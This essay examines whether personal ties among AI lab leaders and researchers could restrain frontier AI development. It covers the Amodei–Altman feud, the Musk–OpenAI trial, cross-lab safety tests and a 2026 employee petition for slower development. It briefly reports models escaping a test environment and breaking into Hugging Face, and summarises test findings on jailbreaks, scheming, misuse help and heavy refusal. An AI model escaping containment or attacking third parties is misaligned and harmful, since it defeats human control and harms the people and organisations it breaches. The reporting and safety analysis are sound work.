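Hassabis hoped to restrain AI development by gathering the best developers into a single team, so that nobody would need to race. He sometimes imagined them working at a secluded research centre. Suleyman pushed hardest for Google to accept an outside board on ethics and safety.

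The likely members already knew one another. In January 2015, Musk, Tallinn and Legg took part in an evening session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", according to the conference programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

The board met later that year at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. In December, Musk and Altman launched OpenAI as a rival, and their announcement named Hoffman and Thiel among the donors. Hassabis was angry. According to Mallaby, he felt that he had invited the guests in good faith and that they had used what they heard to "double-cross him".

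In May 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for somebody other than Google to develop it first, and he suggested a nonprofit structure through which the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The emails became exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit.

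The emails weaken the charge of a double-cross because the proposal came from Altman, and the review does not place him at the SpaceX meeting. The review also mentions no promise by Musk or Hoffman to stay out of the field. The board was weak as a restraint network because Hassabis wanted powerful people on it, and anyone powerful enough to be useful could also finance a competitor. He told them his plans, apparently without first getting a commitment from them. Szilard, by contrast, asked people to keep quiet when he told them something dangerous, and Maurice Goldhaber kept quiet.

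Hassabis seems to have kept dealing with Hoffman after the episode. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which also draws on Mallaby, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent of Google again. Lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years before it failed. The pledge probably came after the SpaceX meeting. If so, Hassabis was willing, when they shared a goal, to work with a man he thought had betrayed him.

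### The house on Delano Avenue

Some of OpenAI's early staff came from a group house in San Francisco, where much of the company's later trouble also began. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and people close to the companies' leaders, for a history of the feud that To Vima republished in 2026.

In early 2016, Dario Amodei was an AI researcher at Google. He lived with his sister Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation close to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, had become friends with Daniela at Stripe and often visited. He had already tried and failed to recruit Dario for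 OpenAI's founding team.

Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky once argued about what to tell people about AI. Brockman said that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers should inform all 300 million Americans. The other two doubted it was wise to publicize the boldest forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing that they didn't want the public to know what was happening, and years later he saw the exchange as an early sign of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on AI's dangers, so Brockman's reading seems too harsh, at least as a description of Amodei today.

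Amodei remembers the house as less important for AI. When Emily Chang asked in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* what the housemates had debated, he said that he was a biological scientist then and had advised Karnofsky's foundation on global health and biology. He may have been thinking of an earlier year, since two of his Anthropic co-founders remember him at Google. In a conversation the company recorded, one recalls sitting next to him at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and the other recalls trying to interview him in 2015 and having to deal with Google's press office.

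By mid-2016 Amodei had joined OpenAI, where he and Brockman stayed up late training AI agents to play video games. The guest list for a January 2017 conference on AI's future at Asilomar in California included both Amodei and Altman (Future of Life Institute, *Asilomar bios*, 2017).

### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation answered with a bigger proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do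 what people intend.

The foundation also disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. It thought the existing informal relationships would help the two organisations communicate, but these ties also made Karnofsky a less independent overseer. He was to help supervise safety at OpenAI, where two of his housemates worked, and both of them advised the foundation that was paying for his seat.

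Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the foundation generally stopped publicly disclosing relationships of this kind in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Its decision-makers still consider relationships before approving a grant, which may be enough to manage conflicts of interest inside the foundation. But without public disclosures, it is harder for outsiders to see how much the field depends on friendships.

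The grant is also relevant to whether laboratories would withhold technology. When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed, because institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI had written that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, and Open Philanthropy no longer saw a clear disagreement. Amodei and Karnofsky had argued with Brockman about a similar question at the house. Their conversations may have helped change OpenAI's position, but it changed before the grant, and other people were making the same argument.

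### How Amodei and Altman became competitors

Amodei began to lose trust in his colleagues in 2017, before Altman was running OpenAI day to day. Musk, then the main donor, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to list every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the staff of 60 lost their jobs, including one future co-founder of Anthropic. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei was horrified and thought it needlessly cruel.

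That autumn an adviser Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation suggesting that the nonprofit could coordinate AI companies with one another, and later with the US government, in the hope of eventually creating something like an international regime for advanced AI. This is about as close as anyone at OpenAI is known to have come to proposing a restraint network. Brockman saw it as a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason. He trusted his colleagues less afterwards and considered quitting.

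Musk left in early 2018, and Altman took charge. Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever would not be running the laboratory, and Altman promised that they would not. Amodei then learned by chance in a meeting that Altman had told the two men they could fire him as chief executive if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that the two promises conflicted, although Altman could technically keep both, because Brockman and Sutskever could have the power to fire him without running the laboratory.

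The next quarrel was over the language models that became the GPT series. Brockman wanted to work on them, but Amodei, the research director, did not want him involved. Daniela, the project's co-lead, offered to give up that role rather than let Brockman join. Altman lobbied for Brockman but reluctantly gave way. Amodei was also angry to learn that Altman and Brockman had not told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, he told the board that Amodei would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed not to "denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

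A few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela called the executive into the room, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. In March 2020, Brockman wrote a review of Daniela that accused her of using bureaucracy to get her way. Altman called it "tough but fair", and Daniela rebutted it point by point. By the end of the year, the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others had decided to leave. Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said that he would only stay if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

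Amodei has explained his departure in slightly different ways:

- He told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders did not seem to be taking seriously the need to build the technology in the right way.
- In an interview that The Decoder summarised, he denied that technical disagreements were the cause and said that he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity.
- He told Chang that he and OpenAI had disagreed about safety but that he could have lived with that. What made it impossible to stay, he said, was dishonesty and the sense that people's values "are not what they say they are".

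Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) puts more weight on the disagreement about danger, saying that Anthropic's founders differed fundamentally from Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Hagey and Jin also cite conflicts over power and credit. Amodei's terms for staying support them, since he asked for a different boss and distance from one colleague. But someone who thought the chief executive could not be trusted with a dangerous technology would ask for the same things, so the terms do not show which motive was stronger.

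Altman has said less in public about the break, and he complains mainly about what followed. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*, he said on the *Core Memory* podcast in April 2026 that "doomerism talk" had not helped and criticised "the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI". He has a point about the rhetoric. Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies in messages to colleagues, likened the court fight between Altman and Musk to one between Hitler and Stalin, and called a political donation by Brockman "evil". In early 2026, after Altman announced a deal for classified work with the Pentagon while Anthropic was in a dispute with it, Amodei wrote to staff that OpenAI was "mendacious". But others share Amodei's complaint about Altman. VandeHei, summarising Kevin Roose's reporting, writes that countless former colleagues accuse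 Altman of telling different people different things.

The lack of trust may have affected an important release. The *Book review* of Mallaby's biography recounts that OpenAI rushed to launch ChatGPT in 2022 because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was not about to release it. The two companies' leaders had worked together until two years earlier and could have asked one another. OpenAI might not have believed the answer, and it had commercial reasons to release ChatGPT anyway. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

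The break has never been total. When OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger that might have put Amodei in charge of both, according to Sutskever's deposition, which Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

### Musk against Altman

Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google would not develop advanced AI first, and Musk put $38 million into it in its first years. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of shifting to making money behind his back. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came without conditions. They also said OpenAI had to restructure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported.

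The case went to trial before a jury in Oakland, California. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to reject Musk's claims, Fortune (2026) reported. They found only that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk countered that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, when OpenAI removed the caps on its profits.

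The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the jury's advisory verdict. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, or consider its accusation that Musk had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes that accusation as an "unclean hands" defence, meaning that someone who has acted wrongly in a matter should not win a claim over it. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", that the only question was when they did it, and that he would appeal. Musk and Altman can each still believe that the other betrayed OpenAI, because no court has decided whether either did.

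### Amodei and Hassabis

The relationship between Amodei and Hassabis best supports the hope that personal ties could restrain frontier AI. Amodei says he has known Hassabis for 15 years, so they would have met in about 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and Amodei worked in biophysics. That was roughly a decade before Anthropic was founded.

Amodei told Chang that he and Hassabis imitate each other in a friendly way. Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind, built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Anthropic wants to do something in biology too. Anthropic studied interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, and DeepMind took it up as well. "That's Demis and me inspiring each other," Amodei said. A company that copies a rival's safety technique makes everyone slightly safer and need not give up any revenue, whereas an agreement to slow down would require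 both companies to give something up.

Amodei and Hassabis have also appeared in public together, in Paris in 2025 and at Davos in January 2026. In the Davos conversation, which the World Economic Forum published, they largely agreed about the danger and disagreed somewhat about timing. Amodei thought a model that could match a Nobel laureate in many fields might be only a year or two away. Hassabis still gave a 50 per cent chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei said that something could go wrong if "we're all racing" so fast that there are no guardrails. Hassabis wondered whether the "self-improvement loop that we're all working on" could close without a human in it, and said such a system would carry risks. The two get on and share these worries, but both said on that stage that they were working on recursive self-improvement.

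In May 2026, the Financial Times' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Hassabis had invested his own money in Anthropic at an early stage. The newspaper did not report how much he invested or when. People close to Anthropic told it that Amodei regards Hassabis as a role model. Semafor also covered the story, but it relied on the Financial Times' report and had no separate evidence.

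Hassabis's early personal investment in Anthropic suggests that he thought well of Amodei, or at least of the company's prospects. Its effect on restraint is less clear. If Hassabis kept the stake, he gains when Anthropic does well, which should make their rivalry less bitter. But he also loses money if Anthropic slows down and its value falls, and so does Google, which has invested billions in the company. Hassabis has backed many people he knows, including Suleyman, who started Inflection AI after DeepMind, and Hassabis's longtime collaborator David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence.

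Nearly all the public testimony to the friendship comes from Amodei's side. Hassabis's reported investment is some of the best evidence from his side, along with his response in September 2026 to Amodei's call for a slower pace, which Musk and Altman had already backed. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

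### Which pairs could work together

| Pair | Type of tie | State in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hassabis | Acquaintances since about 2011; reported personal investment | Friendly; their companies exchange safety ideas | *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*; Financial Times |
| Amodei and Altman | Colleagues at OpenAI, 2016–2020 | Open distrust | Hagey and Jin; VandeHei |
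| Altman and Musk | Co-founders of OpenAI | Opponents in court; Musk has said he will appeal | Semafor; The Decoder |
| Musk and Hassabis | Investor and founder | Fell out in 2014–15; little public evidence of repair | *Book review* |
| Daniela Amodei and Brockman | Friends from Stripe, then colleagues | Fell out by 2020; senior figures at rival companies | Hagey and Jin |
| Hassabis and Suleyman | Co-founders of DeepMind; later investor and founder | Work for competitors | Financial Times |

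Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk form six pairs. One is friendly, three have fallen out badly, and two, Altman with Hassabis and Amodei with Musk, have left much less of a public record. Amodei wants a trustworthy majority to set standards, which would need three of the four. Any three include at least one pair who have fallen out, so no majority could rest an agreement on trust alone. A group of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman would include the rift between Amodei and Altman, for instance, and replacing Altman with Musk would bring in the one between Musk and Hassabis. Still, the leaders' September endorsements of a slower pace show that hostile pairs can at least agree in public.

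### Does acquaintance breed trust?

Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the people who left OpenAI with him to found Anthropic shared the beliefs that bigger models would keep improving and that they also needed work on safety. He also said that "we really trusted each other". In a conversation Anthropic recorded, one co-founder says he has known many of the others for more than a decade.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the founders selected themselves. Those who trusted Dario Amodei left with him, while others who had worked with him for just as long stayed. Anthropic's founding team and its feud with OpenAI both grew out of the same years in the same offices. Brockman's friendship with Daniela Amodei predated OpenAI and helped bring both siblings into his circle, but it did not prevent the fight over their peer reviews.

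Acquaintance seems to make people surer of their opinions of one another, whether good or bad. Which way the opinion goes matters in the stag hunt described earlier, where a laboratory scores 3 if both hold back, 1 if it holds back alone and 2 if it races. Let p be the laboratory's estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and racing is worth 2, so it should hold back if p is at least 1/2. For a stranger, p might start near 1/2. Fifteen years of friendly dealings could put Amodei's p for Hassabis well above that. Four years of working for Altman could put his p for Altman well below it, so the two might find it easier to cooperate if they knew each other less well.

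In each friendship that broke, the people involved were competing for control of the same organisation. Musk wanted to own DeepMind and could not. The Amodeis and Brockman fought over who would work on the language models, and Amodei and Altman fought over who reported to whom. Amodei and Hassabis have never had to settle a question of control between them, so nobody knows whether their trust would survive one. A shared safety standard might never raise such a question, but pacing probably would. Two companies that agree to slow down have to decide how much each may train, and either could suspect that the terms favour the other.

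### Founded by people who distrusted the last laboratory

OpenAI and Anthropic fit well with the common story that each AI laboratory was founded by people who did not trust the one before. Altman proposed OpenAI so that somebody other than Google would build AI first, and Anthropic's Amodei left OpenAI because he had stopped believing its leaders. The story also fits xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI, though he also wanted a successful AI company of his own. Of the four laboratories, only DeepMind does not fit, because it had no earlier frontier laboratory to distrust.

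The distrust was of different kinds, though. Musk and Altman distrusted Google as an owner, and Musk's dislike of Hassabis dates from a failed purchase. Amodei distrusted individuals he had worked with. An agreement might ease distrust of a company by limiting what any one company can do with its power, but it would do little to ease Amodei's distrust, since he doubts that Altman means what he says.

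Across the wider industry, people leave AI laboratories for money and independence as well as out of distrust, and investors have funded companies started for all of these reasons. Former DeepMind researchers have founded more than a dozen companies since 2021 and raised at least $14 billion, according to figures the Financial Times took from PitchBook and Dealroom, which track investment. Hassabis put his own money into at least two companies led by former colleagues, which suggests that they did not leave as enemies.

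Friendly departures create some of the same difficulty for restraint as angry ones, because either kind can lead to another company that has to be part of any agreement. Hassabis wanted one team with nobody to race against, but by 2023 there were four leading companies. Any agreement among them has to include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders know each other well and have spent years arguing that the other side cannot be trusted.

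## Ties among senior researchers across laboratories

The feud between Amodei and Altman did not cut their employees off from one another. Many senior researchers at the frontier laboratories have studied, published or worked with people who are now at a rival. These researchers don't decide when a company trains or releases a model, but no company can train one without them, so they have some power to slow the work if their leaders will not.

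### Where the ties come from

Some ties go back to graduate school. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Jan Leike, who has led safety teams at OpenAI and then Anthropic, both did their doctorates under Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence.

Other ties come from joint papers. In 2016 Amodei and Chris Olah, then both at Google, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with John Schulman of OpenAI and three others. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper with turning philosophers' worries about AI into a technical research agenda. In 2017 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Legg and Leike, both at DeepMind, helped write a paper on training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour. They meant the work as safety research, but the method later helped turn raw language models into products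 like ChatGPT.

The most common tie is probably a shared employer. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls Google Brain the main incubator of the people who built the frontier models. Amodei, Olah and Ilya Sutskever all worked there before OpenAI. OpenAI later supplied staff to other laboratories. Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, and six months later became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Three of Murati's colleagues there returned to OpenAI together in January 2026.

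Effective altruism and the wider AI safety community, which are strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, also connect people across companies. Researchers meet at conferences and argue on forums such as LessWrong. MATS, a training programme in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with mentors from several laboratories. Some people also move from funding safety work to doing it, as Joe Carlsmith did when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. These communities can give people at rival companies a shared view of the danger and a way to reach one another, but many of the engineers who train models have never belonged to them.

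### How dense is the network?

Nobody has good enough data to say how closely senior researchers at different laboratories are connected. Fletcher and Khan mapped about 60 leading people onto some 40 organisations and called the network "small and dense". But they chose people with important roles, who have often worked at several important companies, so the map may overstate how connected senior researchers are in general. It also links people mainly through organisations, so two researchers who worked at Google Brain look close even if they never met. A proper estimate would need a full list of senior researchers and a count of the pairs who know each other, and even 60 people make 1,770 pairs.

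The best figures on job moves come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 research and advanced-engineering staff at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 60 per cent of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three rivals: 25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Many presumably still know their old colleagues, but the figures do not show whether they stayed in touch or parted on good terms.

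Research on co-authorship is more careful but addresses other questions. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their terms, safety researchers worry about controlling powerful systems, while ethics researchers study present harms such as bias. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. That share rose to 90.7 per cent when the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, so many of the links between the groups depended on those authors.

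*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, a 2026 analysis of AI preprints, found that academics and company researchers wrote papers together only about a quarter to a third as often as random mixing would predict. Neither analysis shows how often people at OpenAI write papers with people at DeepMind, and Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which the laboratories use to publish much of their work. But both suggest that AI researchers mostly work with people like themselves, so a restraint network that grew out of safety circles could easily miss researchers elsewhere in the field.

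### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models that would have interfered with the tests.

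OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

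OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other look for faults in its models and publish them. This took only modest trust, since anyone could already buy access to these models. OpenAI also warned against sweeping comparisons because each company knew its own models better. The tests could not show what either company was training in private, which a rival would need to know before agreeing to slow down. The researchers could also cooperate only as long as their employers allowed it. According to Techzine, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

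*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for laboratories to work together, including testing one another's models, telling one another about accidents and near misses, sharing computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but its members have disclosed very little about how it works. A pause would require a far greater sacrifice than anything the two companies did in 2025.

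### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

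Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the petition in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

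A copy of the signatory list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the number of people who gave each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

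| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough because the staff figures include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers, and at least one of the Google signers works in its cloud business. Support was stronger near the top. Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anca Dragan, who leads safety at Google DeepMind, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. SmarterX reported that the signers also included Legg and Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

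Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that slowing down would buy time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so survival depended on coordination. His colleague David Clyde feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon.

Other signers wanted much less. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he believed a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Alex Zhao of OpenAI expected coordination among American laboratories to be feasible and saw a race with China as the much bigger threat. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

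The wording allowed these people to sign the same document. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that phrases like "emerging risks" blurred the difference between today's hacking incidents and human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thought it was worth accepting to get so many signatures. An earlier appeal suggests that few laboratory employees would have signed a more explicit statement. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, only six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

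Company support also made the petition easier to sign. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous. The petition is good evidence that people at rival companies share a worry, but weaker evidence that they would defy their employers over it.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected other objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Some critics suspected the big companies of trying to shut out smaller competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a fair challenge to Amodei, who runs one of the companies, but most of the signers cannot stop anything by themselves.

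The signatories could let people at other companies know where they stood. Schulman said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at laboratories in both China and America could see that the others also wanted to slow down. In stag hunt terms, a thousand signatures could raise a laboratory's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. But the rival's leaders make that decision, so their employees' opinions matter only as far as the leaders share them or have to give way to them.

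### Refusal and resignation

Employees can force leaders to give way if enough of them refuse to work. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, and within days he was chief executive again. But they used their power to restore a leader the board had tried to remove, and many owned shares whose value depended on the outcome. Refusing to train a model would put those same shares at risk.

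In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand with Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signers accused the Pentagon of using each company's fear of the others against it, a tactic that could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. More than 450 people signed, almost 400 of them from Google, Engadget reported. They did not threaten to stop work. Altman announced a deal for classified work while Anthropic was still in its dispute with the Pentagon.

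A researcher can also resign and say why. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, rejected both companies in September 2026. He wrote in his resignation post that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Coxon urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

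Coxon had signed "Pacing the Frontier" less than two months before. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing on. If he is right, the distrust between the founders has spread to at least some of their employees.

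Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, and two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employees, the more worried they are. Later that week the leaders of the big laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure on them, but the summer's hacking incidents and the petition had already been putting pressure on them for weeks.

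### Why leaving may not slow a laboratory

Someone who resigns over a concern usually cannot publish the evidence for it, because employment contracts keep model designs and internal test results confidential. Outsiders learn that an employee is alarmed but cannot check the reasons. OpenAI also once asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them that May.

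Ordinary equity discourages people even without such a clause. Coxon left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Having no Anthropic shares makes him a more credible witness, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. It probably also made leaving easier than it would be for someone with years of unsold shares in a company about to go public.

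The laboratories can also replace most people. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7, according to Zeki's figures. A resignation slows a company only to the extent that the replacement does the work less well. That loss may be large for the few people with experience training the biggest models, and larger if a whole team leaves at once. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper have left the company. A cautious person who resigns may also be replaced by someone less cautious.

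Researchers who leave a laboratory tend to take their skills to a competitor. Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) that two prominent researchers left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. DeepMind has reportedly tried to slow such moves with clauses that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months. These clauses slow the spread of know-how, but they also make it harder for researchers to take safety concerns to another laboratory.

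Anthropic's founders brought expertise in both safety and capabilities. Olah brought his interpretability research, which became part of the company's safety work. Jared Kaplan brought his research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, and Anthropic used it to build larger models. Fletcher and Khan conclude that the founders sped up the product race that they had partly hoped to moderate. They also argue that safety-minded researchers keep leaving OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, so OpenAI benefits less from them. But Fletcher and Khan rely mostly on the careers of a few well-known people, and the petition signed by hundreds of OpenAI employees shows that many worried people stayed.

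Staying does not guarantee much influence either. On 6 September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. OpenAI had paused some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in, but on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

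## How rival leaders came to endorse slower development in 2026

The petition put pressure on the laboratories from below. By then their leaders had been discussing common rules for months, mostly about testing, and some had begun to say that AI was moving too fast. On 12 September all four leaders endorsed slowing down.

### Davos and the G7 lunch

When Hassabis and Amodei spoke at Davos in January, Hassabis was the first to raise the idea of slower development. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said a slightly slower pace than even he was predicting might be good for society but "would require some coordination". Amodei, who expected powerful AI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had five to ten years.

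The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He wanted the United States to stop selling them advanced chips. That would leave "a question of competition between me and Demis", he said, and he was very confident that he and Hassabis could work it out.

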